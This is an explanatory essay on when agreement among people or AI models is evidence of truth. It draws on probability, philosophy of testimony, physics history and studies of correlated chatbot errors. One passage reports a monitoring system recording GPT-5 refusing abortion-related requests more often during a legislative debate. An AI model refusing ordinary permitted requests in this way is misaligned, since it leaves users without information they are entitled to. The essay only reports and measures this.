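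The researchers would also need to know what the chatbots were telling people during the trial. Metaxa and Engler point out that companies can change their models without notice, and that nobody can find out what a chatbot would have answered last month. They therefore propose asking chatbots the same questions every day or week and keeping the answers. Their system, AI Watchman, does this weekly for hundreds of topics. In September 2025, while the Texas legislature was debating a bill to restrict abortion medication, AI Watchman recorded GPT-5 refusing abortion-related requests more often. The rate returned to normal a week later. A chatbot's answers to the same question vary at random, and Metaxa and Engler estimate that researchers must ask each question 15 to 25 times to get a reliable result.

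Records like these would track chatbots' answers, which can become more similar without any change in what people believe. But if researchers also surveyed the same people regularly, they could treat each unannounced change in a chatbot's answers as an experiment. When one company's chatbot began to answer a factual question differently and its rivals' chatbots did not, researchers could compare its users with the rivals' users to see whether beliefs about that question changed, in which direction, and whether they became more alike.

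## When agreement is evidence of truth

If surveys like these found people's beliefs about some question becoming more alike, people might all be learning the truth or all picking up the same mistake. Their agreement is evidence for a claim only to the degree that they would be more likely to agree on it if it were true than if it were false.

Five people see a car cross a junction, and all five say the light was red. Each is right about such things 80 percent of the time, and they have not talked to each other. If the light was red, the chance that all five would say so is 0.8⁵, or about 33 percent. If it was green, the chance is 0.2⁵, or about 0.03 percent. Their agreement therefore multiplies the odds that the light was red by the ratio of these chances, which is 1,024. Someone who began by thinking red and green equally likely should now be 99.9 percent sure it was red.

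Now suppose only one of them was looking at the light, and the other four repeat what that person told them. All five will agree whatever happened. Their agreement multiplies the odds by 0.8/0.2, or 4, the same as the one witness's report alone, so the same listener should be only 80 percent sure.

A listener often can't tell which of these situations they are in. If there is a 10 percent chance that all five witnesses are repeating one source, their agreement multiplies the odds by:

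(0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.8⁵) / (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.2⁵) ≈ 18

The same calculation for other numbers of witnesses gives a surprising result:

| Witnesses who all agree | Odds multiplied by, if they are certainly independent | Odds multiplied by, if there is a 10% chance of a single source |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 16 | 12 |
| 4 | 256 | 21 |
| 5 | 1,024 | 18 |
| 10 | about 1 million | 9 |
| 20 | about 1 trillion | 4.5 |

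A slight suspicion that witnesses share a source removes most of the value of their agreement, and after the fourth witness, each additional one who agrees weakens the case. Twenty independent people who are each right 80 percent of the time would all be right only about 1 percent of the time, so if twenty people with that accuracy all agree, they are probably repeating someone.

### Majorities and averages

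Witnesses usually disagree somewhat, and people then tend to go with the majority. The French mathematician Condorcet worked out in 1785 when this is sensible. If voters choose between two answers, each is right more than half the time, and their mistakes are independent, then a majority is more likely to be right than any single voter, and almost certain to be right when there are enough voters. If each voter is right 60 percent of the time, the majority is right about 75 percent of the time with 11 voters and about 98 percent of the time with 101.

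A group of 101 copies of one voter is right only 60 percent of the time, the same as that voter alone. In an intermediate case, 101 voters take their opinions from three independent newspapers, each right 60 percent of the time, and about a third of the voters read each one. The majority is then right about 65 percent of the time, the same as a majority of three independent voters.

Independence does not make a majority reliable when its voters tend to be wrong. If each of the 101 voters is right only 40 percent of the time, perhaps because the question is misleading, the majority is right about 2 percent of the time. Condorcet's theorem therefore gives no reason to trust a majority on a question that most people are likely to get wrong.

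Shared errors also limit what an average of several estimates can achieve. Statisticians can calculate how many independent sources a group of related ones is worth:

**effective number of sources = n / (1 + (n − 1) × correlation)**

Here n is the number of sources, and the correlation measures how much their errors vary together, from 0 if the errors are unrelated to 1 if they are identical. The formula gives the number of independent sources whose average would scatter as widely around the truth as the average of these n sources. It assumes that all sources are equally reliable and that every pair has the same correlation.

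| Number of sources | Correlation 0.01 | Correlation 0.1 | Correlation 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.8 | 3.6 | 2.3 |
| 100 | 50 | 9.2 | 3.3 |
| 1,000,000 | 100 | 10 | 3.3 |

If the errors of a million sources have a correlation of 0.3, their average is about as accurate as the average of 3.3 independent sources. Each source's error has a part that all the sources share, which accounts for 30 percent of the variance, and a part of its own. Averaging a million sources removes almost all of the separate errors but leaves the shared part, so the average has about 30 percent of a single source's error variance, as would an average of 3.3 independent sources.

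Finding a different kind of source is therefore often more useful than finding more of the same kind. Ten sources with a correlation of 0.1 are worth 5.3 independent ones, whereas a million sources with a correlation of 0.3 are worth only 3.3. The formula applies to AI models as well as to people, once someone has measured how strongly the models' errors are correlated.

### How people came to agree

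In practice nobody can list every time a group of people was right or wrong, so it is hard to calculate how independent they are. Philosophers have instead looked at how people came to agree.

In *The Fixation of Belief* (1877), the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce described how a state or church can produce agreement by teaching one doctrine from childhood and punishing people who question it. Peirce thought this could work for centuries but would eventually fail, because some people would notice that people in other countries and ages believed something else, and that they themselves held their beliefs only because of where they were born. He wanted people to form their beliefs by a method that depends on "some external permanency", something that stays the same whatever anyone thinks about it.

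A year later, in *How to Make Our Ideas Clear*, Peirce gave the speed of light as an example. One investigator times the eclipses of Jupiter's moons and another uses mirrors in a laboratory. They may get different results at first, but the results move closer together as each investigator improves their method. The investigators can't choose the value they converge on, whereas people who follow an authority agree on whatever doctrine it has picked.

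The moral philosopher Bernard Williams argued in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985) that scientists can hope to converge on an answer because it represents how things are. He thought people might converge on ethical questions too, but that the best explanation would be something else, such as a shared way of life. Philosophers who believe in moral facts reject this, but they can still use his test, which is to ask what best explains an agreement rather than how many people share it. If everyone came to favour the same rate of inheritance tax, we would still need to know why they agreed before treating their agreement as evidence that the rate was right.

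The test is harder to apply than it sounds, because people who agree nearly always think they agree because their belief is true. A useful explanation has to describe how the fact affected what people believe. Residents of a street can say they know the bin lorry comes every Tuesday because they hear it. Someone who has only read the collection day on a leaflet can't explain their belief that way.

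Most people have to rely on experts for most of what they believe, so they need to know how much evidence agreement among experts provides. In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) considers a layperson who hears two experts disagree and can't follow their arguments. Goldman argues that counting how many other experts are on each side may mislead the layperson, because one of the two may be a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. The followers would agree with a false claim as readily as a true one, so their agreement adds no evidence beyond the guru's own opinion, however many of them there are. Goldman raises the same worry about a field in which a small elite forms the opinions and everyone else goes along.

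Credentials do not solve this problem. Goldman treats degrees and professional licences as another form of agreement, because established experts award them to people who have mastered the field's methods and accept what its experts regard as basic facts. If the established experts share a mistake, the newly qualified ones have probably learned it from them.

Coady (2007), in *When experts disagree*, replies that people who depend on someone else's opinion can still add weight to it, for instance if they chose their leader carefully. Jennifer Lackey develops a similar objection in *Disagreement and Belief Dependence* (2013). She points out that people can rely on a source and still judge it for themselves, by checking its record and watching for signs that it has gone wrong.

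The likelihood test shows how much evidence such followers' agreement provides. Suppose an expert is right 80 percent of the time, and a careful follower accepts 90 percent of the expert's true claims and 60 percent of the false ones. That follower's agreement multiplies the odds that a claim is true by 0.9/0.6, or 1.5. An independent witness as reliable as the expert would multiply them by 4, but ten careful followers who each did their own checking would together multiply them by about 58. Goldman's slavish followers accept every claim, true or false, so their agreement multiplies the odds by 1, which leaves them unchanged. Goldman is therefore right about the guru, and Coady and Lackey are right that most people who rely on experts are not like the guru's followers.

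The philosopher Zach Barnett suggests asking whether anyone could have predicted the agreement. If it was certain in advance that two thinkers would reach the same conclusion, their shared belief is no stronger evidence than one of their beliefs alone. This applies to the guru's followers, but also to cases where nobody is copying. Anyone could predict that two chemists will agree on the formula for water, so after hearing from the first, a listener learns almost nothing from the second.

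Coady also draws on economists' work on *information cascades*, in which sensible people end up copying each other. For example, diners might arrive one at a time in a strange town and choose between two restaurants. Each diner has a private tip that is right 80 percent of the time, and each can see where the earlier diners went. The first two have the same tip and go to the same restaurant. The third has a tip for the other one, but sees two choices against it and sensibly joins them. Everyone who comes later does the same. The restaurant may have a hundred customers by the end of the evening, but their choices reflect only the first two tips, which multiply the odds that it is the better one by 16. About one such crowd in 17 gathers at the worse restaurant, and the later diners' tips never correct the mistake, because those diners follow the crowd regardless.

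In *When Is Consensus Knowledge Based?* (2013), Boaz Miller argued that knowledge is the best explanation of a consensus that meets three conditions. First, the people who agree should share standards of evidence and mean the same thing by their terms, so that they agree on more than wording. Second, several different kinds of evidence should appear to support the conclusion. Third, people from varied social backgrounds should accept it, because people with the same interests may agree because it serves them. Miller meant the conditions to help outsiders judge a consensus, since they can often see how varied the evidence and the people are even when they can't follow the science.

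### Two convergences in physics

Many scientists in the nineteenth century doubted that atoms existed. If they exist, 32 grams of oxygen contain a definite number of molecules, which chemists call Avogadro's number. To measure it, the French physicist Jean Perrin suspended tiny grains of resin in water and measured how quickly they thinned out with height. He also tracked how far the grains drifted as molecules knocked them about. In his book *Les Atomes* (1913), he compared his results with values that physicists had worked out from the blue of the sky, the viscosity of gases, the electric charge on small particles and the helium that radium gives off.

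More than a dozen methods gave values for Avogadro's number between about 6.0 and 7.5 × 10²³. The modern value is 6.02 × 10²³. If there were no atoms, there would have been no reason to expect similar results, and they could have differed by factors of thousands. Suppose each result had then been equally likely to have any of ten powers of ten. The chance of twelve further methods all giving the same power of ten as the first would have been one in a trillion. The methods shared some theory about how molecules move, so they were not completely independent, but a mistake about the colour of the sky could hardly have affected Perrin's count of resin grains.

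*Escape from Zanzibar* (Isaac, 2022) describes how measurements of the speed of light, Peirce's example of successful convergence, later went wrong for more than ten years. In 1935 a team that the physicist Albert Michelson had led until his death published a value from almost 3,000 observations in California. Other physicists then got nearly the same result with different equipment, and in 1942 Raymond Birge, who specialised in surveys of such measurements, recommended a value based on all of them.

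| Source | Speed of light in km/s |
|---|---|
| Michelson's team, 1935 | 299,774 ± 6 |
| Anderson, 1937 | 299,771 ± 15 |
| Hüttel, 1940 | 299,771 ± 10 |
| Anderson, 1941 | 299,776 ± 14 |
| Birge's recommendation, 1942 | 299,776 ± 4 |
| Essen, 1947 | 299,793 ± 9 |
| Aslakson, 1949 | 299,792.4 ± 2.4 |
| Bergstrand, 1950 | 299,792.7 ± 0.25 |

The later values are about four standard deviations from Birge's recommendation. In 1957, Birge noted that eight results from six investigators, using four completely different methods, had agreed about twice as well as expected from their stated errors. His explanation was that new equipment gives odd results at first, so the investigator looks for faults until the result is close to the accepted value, and then stops looking.

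Even a completely honest investigator who works like this will find the faults that move a result away from the accepted value and miss those that move it closer. The physicists would therefore have tended to agree on the accepted value whether or not it was right. Birge had also helped to create that value. Isaac points out that Birge proposed 299,776 in 1934, partly from the California team's early data. Birge also made the team's margin of error small by setting aside the observations that scattered most widely. With those included, the margin would have been ± 13.3, and the true speed would have been less than one and a half standard deviations from the team's result.

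People who needed accurate distances exposed the mistake. During the Second World War, British engineers guided bombers by timing radar signals, and found that the official speed of light gave consistently wrong positions. A higher value removed most of the error. Carl Aslakson had the same trouble when he used an American radar system for surveying. He checked his equipment and calculations, then worked backwards from distances that surveyors had measured on the ground to get a speed of 299,792.4 kilometres per second. He later learned that Mary Jane Camplair of the Army Map Service had analysed the same discrepancy herself, and that her result implied 299,792.3. The surveyors' distances were the kind of external check that Peirce had in mind, because they did not depend on what physicists believed about light.

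So Peirce was right that investigators would eventually correct the value, although he did not say how long it would take. The case is more awkward for Miller, because six people using four methods looks very much like the variety of evidence he asked for. An outsider in 1942 would have had little reason to suspect a problem. The best clue was that the results agreed too well. In *Systematic errors in physical constants*, Youden observed that when two laboratories measured a constant independently, their results almost always differed by many times their estimated errors. Results that agree more closely than their stated errors would predict are therefore unusual enough to call for an explanation.

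*Assessing Uncertainty in Physical Constants* (Henrion and Fischhoff 2002, first published in 1986) describes a case similar to that of the speed of light. Six measurements of a rare asymmetry in the behaviour of particles, all made before 1973, agreed reasonably well. Later, more accurate measurements differ from their average by about seven standard deviations, and nobody has found anything in the experimental procedures that explains the difference. A single faulty input can also mislead a careful experimenter. Robert Millikan's 1912 value for the charge of the electron was wrong by three standard deviations because he used a wrong figure for the viscosity of air. Isaac, citing Henrion and Fischhoff's historical record, adds that the recommended values of physical constants have often jumped outside the margins of error that earlier experts had given them.

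Physicists now guard against this with *blind analysis*, in which researchers hide the final result from themselves until they have finished correcting for errors. That way, they can't stop looking for errors just because the result seems right.

The value physicists accepted for the speed of light in 1941 was off by only about 17 km/s, or 0.006 percent, while Perrin's results differed from one another by up to 25 percent. Perrin's results still agreed well enough to be excellent evidence that atoms exist, though they were poor evidence for the exact value of Avogadro's number. Similarly, the close agreement on the speed of light was good evidence that it was slightly under 300,000 km/s, but poor evidence for the last two digits.

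### When people see each other's estimates

The physicists knew what others had found before they settled on their own results. Experiments on the wisdom of crowds can test how such knowledge affects people's answers, because researchers can randomly choose who sees other people's answers and already know the correct ones.

In the Zurich experiment by Lorenz and colleagues, estimates converged without a significant fall in crowd error. Participants sat in 12 groups of 12. After each round, they saw the group's average for some questions, everyone's estimates for others, and nothing for the rest. The researchers also scored each group by where the truth lay among its 12 estimates, from 6 if it was between the two middle estimates to 0 if it was outside the whole range. Seeing other people's answers lowered the score by about one point, so anyone consulting the group had to consider one more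 estimate on each side to include the truth.

Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017), in *The Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds*, got a more encouraging result. They asked people online to estimate quantities such as the number of sweets in a jar, and placed them in networks of 40. In the decentralised networks, everyone saw the average answer of four other people and could revise their answer twice. The crowd's error fell in 12 of the 13 decentralised networks, and the average across all 13 fell from 0.70 to 0.62 standard deviations. A control group whose members revised their answers alone hardly improved.

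This happened because the people who started out more accurate changed their answers less. Suppose the true answer is 100, one person guesses 100 and another guesses 140. If both move halfway towards each other, they meet at 120, which was already their average. But if the accurate person moves only a tenth of the way and the other moves halfway, they end up at 104 and 120, and their average falls to 112. In the experiment, the networks where accurate people changed their answers least also improved the most.

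Other participants were in star-shaped networks, where one randomly chosen person saw the average of everyone else's answers and the other 39 saw only that person's. These groups moved towards the central person's answer. The crowd error fell from 0.56 to 0.32 when this pulled them towards the truth, and rose from 0.84 to 1.01 when it pulled them away. Choosing the central person by past performance would not have helped much, because people who did well on one question were hardly more likely to do well on the next.

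A source that a whole population consults may know far more than everyone else. *Dynamical networks of influence in small group discussions* reports that groups do well when their most skilled members have the most influence. It also reports that a group with both good and bad performers eventually does better by discussion than by simple averaging, as its members learn whom to follow. So a central source can make people more accurate if it deserves its influence, but their agreement with it is not further evidence that it is right.

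Several things probably explain why the two experiments' results differ, including the number of participants. Becker (2018), in a dissertation that includes the network study, ran simulations with the Zurich data and concluded that the experiment had too few participants to detect an improvement of this kind. Lorenz and colleagues had noted a slight fall in crowd error. The difference in what participants saw is a less likely explanation, because Jayles, Sire and Kurvers (2021), in *Impact of sharing full versus averaged social information on social influence*, found that people's accuracy improved about as much when they saw an average as when they saw every estimate.

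Whether social influence makes a crowd more accurate also depends on the question. In Zurich, people guessed how many inhabitants Switzerland has per square kilometre. The answer was 184 and the median guess was 130, but a few enormous guesses raised the mean to 2,644. The researchers measured the crowd's error with the geometric mean, which such guesses affect less. It was 132, which was too low. Some participants saw the ordinary mean, which drew their estimates upwards, and this happened to be towards the truth. On a question where people usually guess too high, the same influence could have made the crowd less accurate.

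Wild guesses also affect whether a group does better with equal or centralised influence. Centola (2022), in *Network Science of Collective Intelligence*, calls centralisation the key network property governing the wisdom of the crowd. But *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence* reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 people and found that neither equal nor centralised networks are always better. When first estimates were spread fairly evenly, groups did better if influence was equal. When a few estimates were extremely high, groups did better if one person had more influence than the rest, because a simple average includes every wild guess, whereas a person chosen at random is unlikely to have made one.

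The results of the two experiments are also more alike than their conclusions suggest. In the decentralised networks of Becker and colleagues, the spread of answers fell by 43 percent, but the crowd's error fell by only about 11 percent. Before people saw each other's answers, the group's average was typically about 0.7 standard deviations of the group's answers away from the truth. Afterwards it was about 1.1 away. The groups had become more accurate, but someone who judged their accuracy by how closely they agreed would have been further off than before. Lorenz and colleagues had found the same problem in Zurich.

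Both experiments used numerical estimates, but many public disputes are about whether something is true or false, and Becker warns that the results may differ for those. On yes-or-no questions, more confident people tend to be more accurate only when the majority is already right. When the majority is wrong, the more confident people may be the mistaken ones, and discussion could strengthen the error.

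### Questions to ask about any convergence

- Would these people have agreed on the claim even if it were false?
- How many of them examined evidence or checked their source, and how many only repeated it?
- Could one mistake, such as a wrong figure that everyone used, have affected all their methods?
- Did they know the accepted answer before they settled on their own?
- Do they agree more closely than people with their usual rate of error should?
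- What would it have cost someone to disagree?
- Does the agreement support the exact claim, or only a rougher version of it?

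## How far AI models agree, and whether their agreement predicts correct answers

When three chatbots give the same answer, each may have good grounds for it, or all three may be repeating one mistake from their overlapping training data. Which is more likely depends on how similar the models are, especially in the mistakes they make.

### Similar answers to open-ended requests

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) used the WildChat conversations to collect 26,070 requests with no single right answer, such as requests for a story or a slogan. They gave 100 of these to more than 70 models and describe the results for 25 of the models in detail. Each model answered each request 50 times, with settings meant to make its answers vary.

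Researchers measured similarity with software that turns each answer into a list of numbers, giving texts with similar meanings similar lists. Two answers score near 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. When one model answered the same request 50 times, the average similarity between its answers was above 0.8 in 79 percent of cases. Between different models, the average ranged from 0.71 to 0.82 depending on the pair. For example, DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o both used the words "Elevate your iPhone with our" to advertise a phone case.

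These scores are much higher than those of answers paired at random, which fall between 0.1 and 0.2, but a random pair might consist of a slogan and a poem, and Jiang and colleagues say that it is not a matched comparison. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) looked at answers to the same request that expressed different ideas. These typically scored about 0.7, and 20 to 32 percent of them scored above 0.8. Much of the measured similarity therefore comes from answering the same request. But not all of it does, because the original study's pairs scored above 0.8 two to three times as often as the pairs with different ideas.

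The best-known example in *Artificial Hivemind* is a request for a metaphor about time, where the answers seemed to form two clusters, one about rivers and one about weavers. Schaeffer and colleagues repeated the request with 15 newer models. The 750 answers contained 37 different comparisons, but 80.5 percent included a river. Time was among the least varied of the 12 topics they tried, and the models reliably gave more varied answers when asked for variety.

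Neither study asked people for metaphors, and many people might also say "river". In Emily Wenger's experiment, which did include people, the models' ideas were more alike than the people's. Models therefore probably give more uniform answers to open-ended requests than people do, though the similarity scores exaggerate the difference.

### The same wrong answers

Two models can both say that Paris is the capital of France because it is true, so their agreement doesn't show that they share a source. For this reason, in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) looked only at questions both models in a pair got wrong and counted how often they chose the same wrong answer.

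In two public collections of multiple-choice results, AI models chose the same wrong answer more often than they would have by chance. The first collection covers 71 models and 14,042 questions. When two models both answered a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had picked randomly among the three wrong options. The second covers 349 models and 12,032 questions, most with ten options. There the rate was 42 percent, compared with 13 percent for random picking.

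Models from the same company matched more often, by about 2 percentage points in the first collection and 7 in the second. Based on the coefficients that Kim and colleagues report, two models that are both one standard deviation more accurate than average would match about 13 points more often in the first collection and 5 in the second. One pair from different companies, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3, gave the same wrong answer on 99.87 percent of the questions that both missed. The researchers knew of no public statement connecting the two models.

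Random picking is a low baseline, though, because exam writers include tempting wrong options, and people fall for the same ones. Mistakes in the answer key also inflate the count of shared errors, because two models that both give the true answer are marked wrong together. Accurate models make few real mistakes, so these false ones make up more of their total, which may partly explain why agreement on errors rises with accuracy.

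How much an agreement is worth also depends on how often two models fail on the same question in the first place. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found an average error correlation of 0.46 among 15 models on a mixed set of questions. Suppose two models are each right on 80 percent of four-option questions, and their errors have a correlation of 0.5. The chance that both are wrong is then:

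0.2 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.12

The first term is the overlap expected from independent errors, and the second is the extra overlap from correlation. The table shows what would happen on 100 questions.

| How the two models' errors are related | Both right | Both give the same wrong answer | Share of matching answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, with wrong options picked at random | 64 | 1.3 | 98% |
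| Independent, with the same wrong option 60% of the time | 64 | 2.4 | 96% |
| Correlation of 0.5, with the same wrong option 60% of the time | 72 | 7.2 | 91% |
| Two copies of one model | 80 | 20 | 80% |

In the third row, which is closest to the measurements, a second model's agreement raises the chance that an answer is right from 80 to 91 percent, but there are still over five times as many shared errors as in the first row. Most of the increase in shared errors comes from the models failing on the same questions, and less from their choosing the same wrong option. Agreement is also weaker evidence on hard questions. If each model were right only half the time, 62.5 percent of their matching answers would be right by the same calculation.

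### Different verdicts on contested claims

Models seem to agree much less when they judge disputed claims. In a May test reported in *Beyond Benchmarks* (Jordanov, 2026), the fact-checking company Lenz gave five leading systems 1,000 claims that its users had recently submitted. The systems were GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3 Pro with and without web search, and Perplexity's Sonar Pro. Each labeled every claim True, Mostly True, Misleading or False, without explanation. The five did not all choose the same label on 672 claims, and on 211 at least one system chose True while another chose False.

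Jordanov summarises the agreement with a statistic called Krippendorff's alpha:

**alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)**

Alpha is 1 if the systems always agree, and 0 if they agree no more than randomly shuffled verdicts would. The version used here counts a disagreement between True and False as worse than one between True and Mostly True. Alpha was 0.639, so the systems disagreed about 36 percent as much as shuffled verdicts would. Researchers usually want an alpha of at least 0.8 before they rely on a set of labels, and treat values between 0.667 and 0.8 as good enough only for tentative conclusions.

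Models can give similar answers to open-ended requests and still disagree about claims like these. When asked for a metaphor, models that learned from similar text tend to give the same popular answer. A borderline claim may have no popular answer, so a slight difference in judgement is enough to change the label. Two models could both consider a claim roughly accurate but missing context, and one might label it Mostly True and the other Misleading. Claude Opus 4.7 used the two middle labels for 45 percent of claims, while Gemini 3 Pro without search used them for 6 percent. The two kinds of study also measure agreement differently, because slogans count as similar if their meanings are close, while verdicts have to match exactly.

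Some of the split in May was probably due to missing information, because three of the five systems could not search the web. In a new version of *Beyond Benchmarks*, Jordanov, Yordanov and Jordanova (2026) repeated the test in the summer with newer models that could all search and reason before answering. They used new claims and a five-step scale, so they warn against comparing the figures directly. The systems were still not unanimous on 63 percent of 997 claims, but alpha was 0.77 and only 34 claims, or 3 percent, received both True and False verdicts. When every system rated its confidence at 9 or 10 out of 10, verdicts were two or more steps apart on only 3 percent of claims.

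Human fact-checkers disagree about such labels too, so some of the disagreement comes from the task. The splits also show that the systems are not copies of one another. If they were, their agreement would not be evidence that they were right. But Lenz had no correct verdicts to compare with, so neither test shows how often the systems were right when all five agreed.

### Asking one model many times

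Before comparing models with each other, researchers looked at whether a single model gives the same answer each time. In 2023, Xuezhi Wang and colleagues published a method called *self-consistency*, which runs a model on the same question many times, with some randomness in its reasoning, and takes the most common answer.

Choosing a model's most common answer works when its correct answers match and its wrong answers vary. If a model gets a sum right 40 percent of the time and gives no single wrong answer more than 10 percent of the time, the most common of 50 answers will almost certainly be right, even though any one answer is more likely to be wrong. But if the model is still right 40 percent of the time and misreads the question in the same way 45 percent of the time, the resulting wrong answer will usually be the most common, and with thousands of attempts it nearly always will be.

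A related method uses a model's inconsistency to flag answers it has made up. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, start by collecting several answers to one question. As *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* explains, the software then groups answers that mean the same thing, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one. Finally, it calculates how spread out the groups are, using a standard measure called entropy:

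**entropy = −Σ p log₂ p**

Here p is the share of answers in each group. Ten answers that all mean the same thing have an entropy of 0, ten split evenly between two meanings have an entropy of 1, and ten with different meanings have an entropy of 3.3. A model that gives a different birth year for an obscure poet each time is probably guessing.

The method catches only arbitrary errors. If the archive contains a widely copied wrong date, the model may repeat that date every time, giving an entropy of 0. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) found that larger models make far fewer inconsistent errors but as many consistent ones, or more. Suppose a small model makes 30 inconsistent and 10 consistent errors in 100 answers, and a larger one makes 5 inconsistent and 10 consistent errors. The larger model makes far fewer errors overall, but a check for inconsistency would miss two-thirds of them, compared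 with a quarter of the small model's.

Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, used 265,000 answers collected by 53 participants in a graduate course to measure how well a model's agreement with itself on a question predicts accuracy. More agreement went with more correct answers in every comparison, but the correlation was only 0.20 to 0.59. On difficult science questions, when at least 80 percent of GPT-4.1's answers to a question matched, the majority answer was wrong 48 percent of the time, compared with 28 percent for a smaller version of the model that reasoned step by step. These percentages will not carry over to newer models, which miss far fewer of these questions. But GPT-4.1 agreed with itself more than the smaller model did and was no more accurate, so greater consistency does not always come with greater accuracy.

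### Whether a vote across models helps

*Too Consistent to Detect* found that consistent errors often differed between models. This is a good reason to ask a second model, though the results of actual votes are less encouraging.

In *Consensus is Not Verification*, Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) pooled 125 answers to each question, 25 from each of five open-weight models, and tried five ways of combining the answers. None improved accuracy consistently across four sets of yes-or-no questions. On questions about events that happened after the models' training, every method did about as well as tossing a coin.

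Their question sets were small, with 100 questions in three of them and 35 in the fourth. The fourth came from Humanity's Last Exam, whose makers had filtered out questions that leading models of the time could answer, so it is less surprising that the models did much worse than guessing on it. A more revealing test showed the models random strings of characters and had them choose A, B, C or D. No choice was correct, but some pairs of models still agreed much more often than they would by chance, which suggests that models share habits of answering as well as facts and misconceptions.

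Majority voting also did poorly on a specialised subject. According to *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent. On 98.4 percent of questions, at least one model answered correctly, but the votes did not show which one. A lawyer who did not know which model was best might still do better with the majority than with a model picked at random.

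Chen explains why adding more models to a vote helps so little. A vote can't produce a correct answer that none of the voters gave, so its accuracy can't exceed the share of questions that at least one model gets right. All 67 models, from 21 providers, failed on the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2 percent. A standard statistical model based on how often pairs of models failed together had predicted about 2 percent.

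Figures for pairs can mislead in this way because they do not determine how often three or more models are wrong together. Suppose chatbots A, B and C answer four questions. Only A is wrong on the first, only B on the second, only C on the third, and all three on the fourth. Each is wrong half the time, and any two are wrong together a quarter of the time, as if their errors were independent. But all three are also wrong together a quarter of the time, twice the one in eight expected if their errors were independent. If instead a different pair had got each of the first three questions wrong and all three chatbots had got the fourth right, the figures for pairs would be the same, but all three would never be wrong together.

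Choosing a varied group of models can slightly reduce wrong answers. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) compared groups of models selected for variety with other groups of similar ability. The varied groups gave fewer wrong answers on all ten sets of questions, though often by less than one in 100. The biggest reduction, 4.3 in 100, was on Humanity's Last Exam, where the varied groups also left more questions unanswered and gave slightly fewer correct answers.

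Using models from different companies may not be enough to keep them from making the same mistakes. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) had pairs of open-weight models judge the same statements. With one method of reading the models' internal states, the error correlation was 0.36 for pairs from the same family and 0.26 for pairs from different families. But the share of false statements that both models accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent, and with another method it rose slightly. Each model's accuracy mattered at least as much as the difference between the two. Gorbett and colleagues also cite *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), in which nine leading models were worth about two independent voters. By the formula for effective sources, that corresponds to a correlation of about 0.44, close to Chen's figure.

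### When models talk to one another

In all of these tests, the models answered separately. Developers increasingly let several models discuss a problem first, which can reduce whatever independence they had. In *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse*, Kong, Lai and colleagues (2026) tested ten models by having three copies of each talk to one another for 200 to 1,000 rounds, with no set topic and no contact with the outside world.

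The copies kept using new words, but the range of subjects they covered soon stopped growing. On a scale where 0 means the same content, text from the last 500 rounds was on average only 0.19 away from text from the first ten. Discussions between people on Reddit, matched for topic and length, covered a wider range.

Kong and colleagues then tried thirteen remedies, including mixing models from different companies, adding participants, and interrupting with unrelated material every 30 rounds. None reliably widened the range. Turning the randomness up to the maximum gave one model, Phi-4, 36 times the vocabulary but made its content narrower. Training a model to be more varied made separate conversations differ more, but mainly because each broke down into a different kind of repetitive nonsense.

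A single model talking to itself showed a similar pattern, so conversation between models may not be the cause. Kong and colleagues suspect that a model that keeps reading its own earlier text reinforces whatever was already common in that text. Their experiment measured the range of topics in aimless conversation, so a team of models with a task and access to new data might behave differently.

*Network Topology Does Not Matter* (2026) measured beliefs more directly, by tracking the probability that small models assigned to a claim as they discussed it. Some models came to agree confidently on false claims. How the researchers connected the models did little to predict a group's final beliefs, although it mattered a great deal in Becker and colleagues' experiments with people. The largest model had nine billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), far fewer than leading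 models have, so these results may not hold for the systems most people use.

### What three matching answers are worth

The same answer from three chatbots deserves more trust than an answer from one, but much less than the same answer from three independent experts. The comparison is most useful when the reader asks each chatbot in a new conversation, without mentioning their own opinion or pasting in another chatbot's reply, since either could make the answers match.

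Gorbett and colleagues gave models pairs of opposite statements, for example that 61 is smaller than 72 and that it is larger. If two models accept both statements, they share an error, which can be detected without knowing which statement is true. Accepting only one statement proves less, because a model could consistently accept the false one and reject the true one.

If the chatbots name their sources, readers should check whether the sources are really different. Voters who consulted several chatbots before the November elections could have been reading the Ballot Brief each time. For anything important, readers should consult at least one source that could have contradicted the chatbots, such as the text of a law or the leaflet in a medicine box.

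Disagreement is often more informative than agreement, because when models disagree, at least one answer is wrong or the question is less clear than it seemed. Agreement is least reassuring on new material that nobody has checked yet. The British charity Full Fact tested chatbots on false claims circulating online, including an AI-generated picture of an aircraft window after an accident on a Ryanair flight. Most of the models it tested on the picture identified it as real. Some chatbots corrected their errors days later, often citing Full Fact's own articles, so any agreement by then depended on a person having investigated.

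To learn how well agreement predicts correct answers, researchers would need to measure how often answers shared by several leading chatbots are false, using questions that people actually ask. Gorbett and colleagues come closest to this, finding that up to 37 percent of the statements two models both accepted were false. But each false statement in their test had a true opposite, so false statements were probably more common than in everyday questions. The models were also mostly much weaker than today's leading ones.

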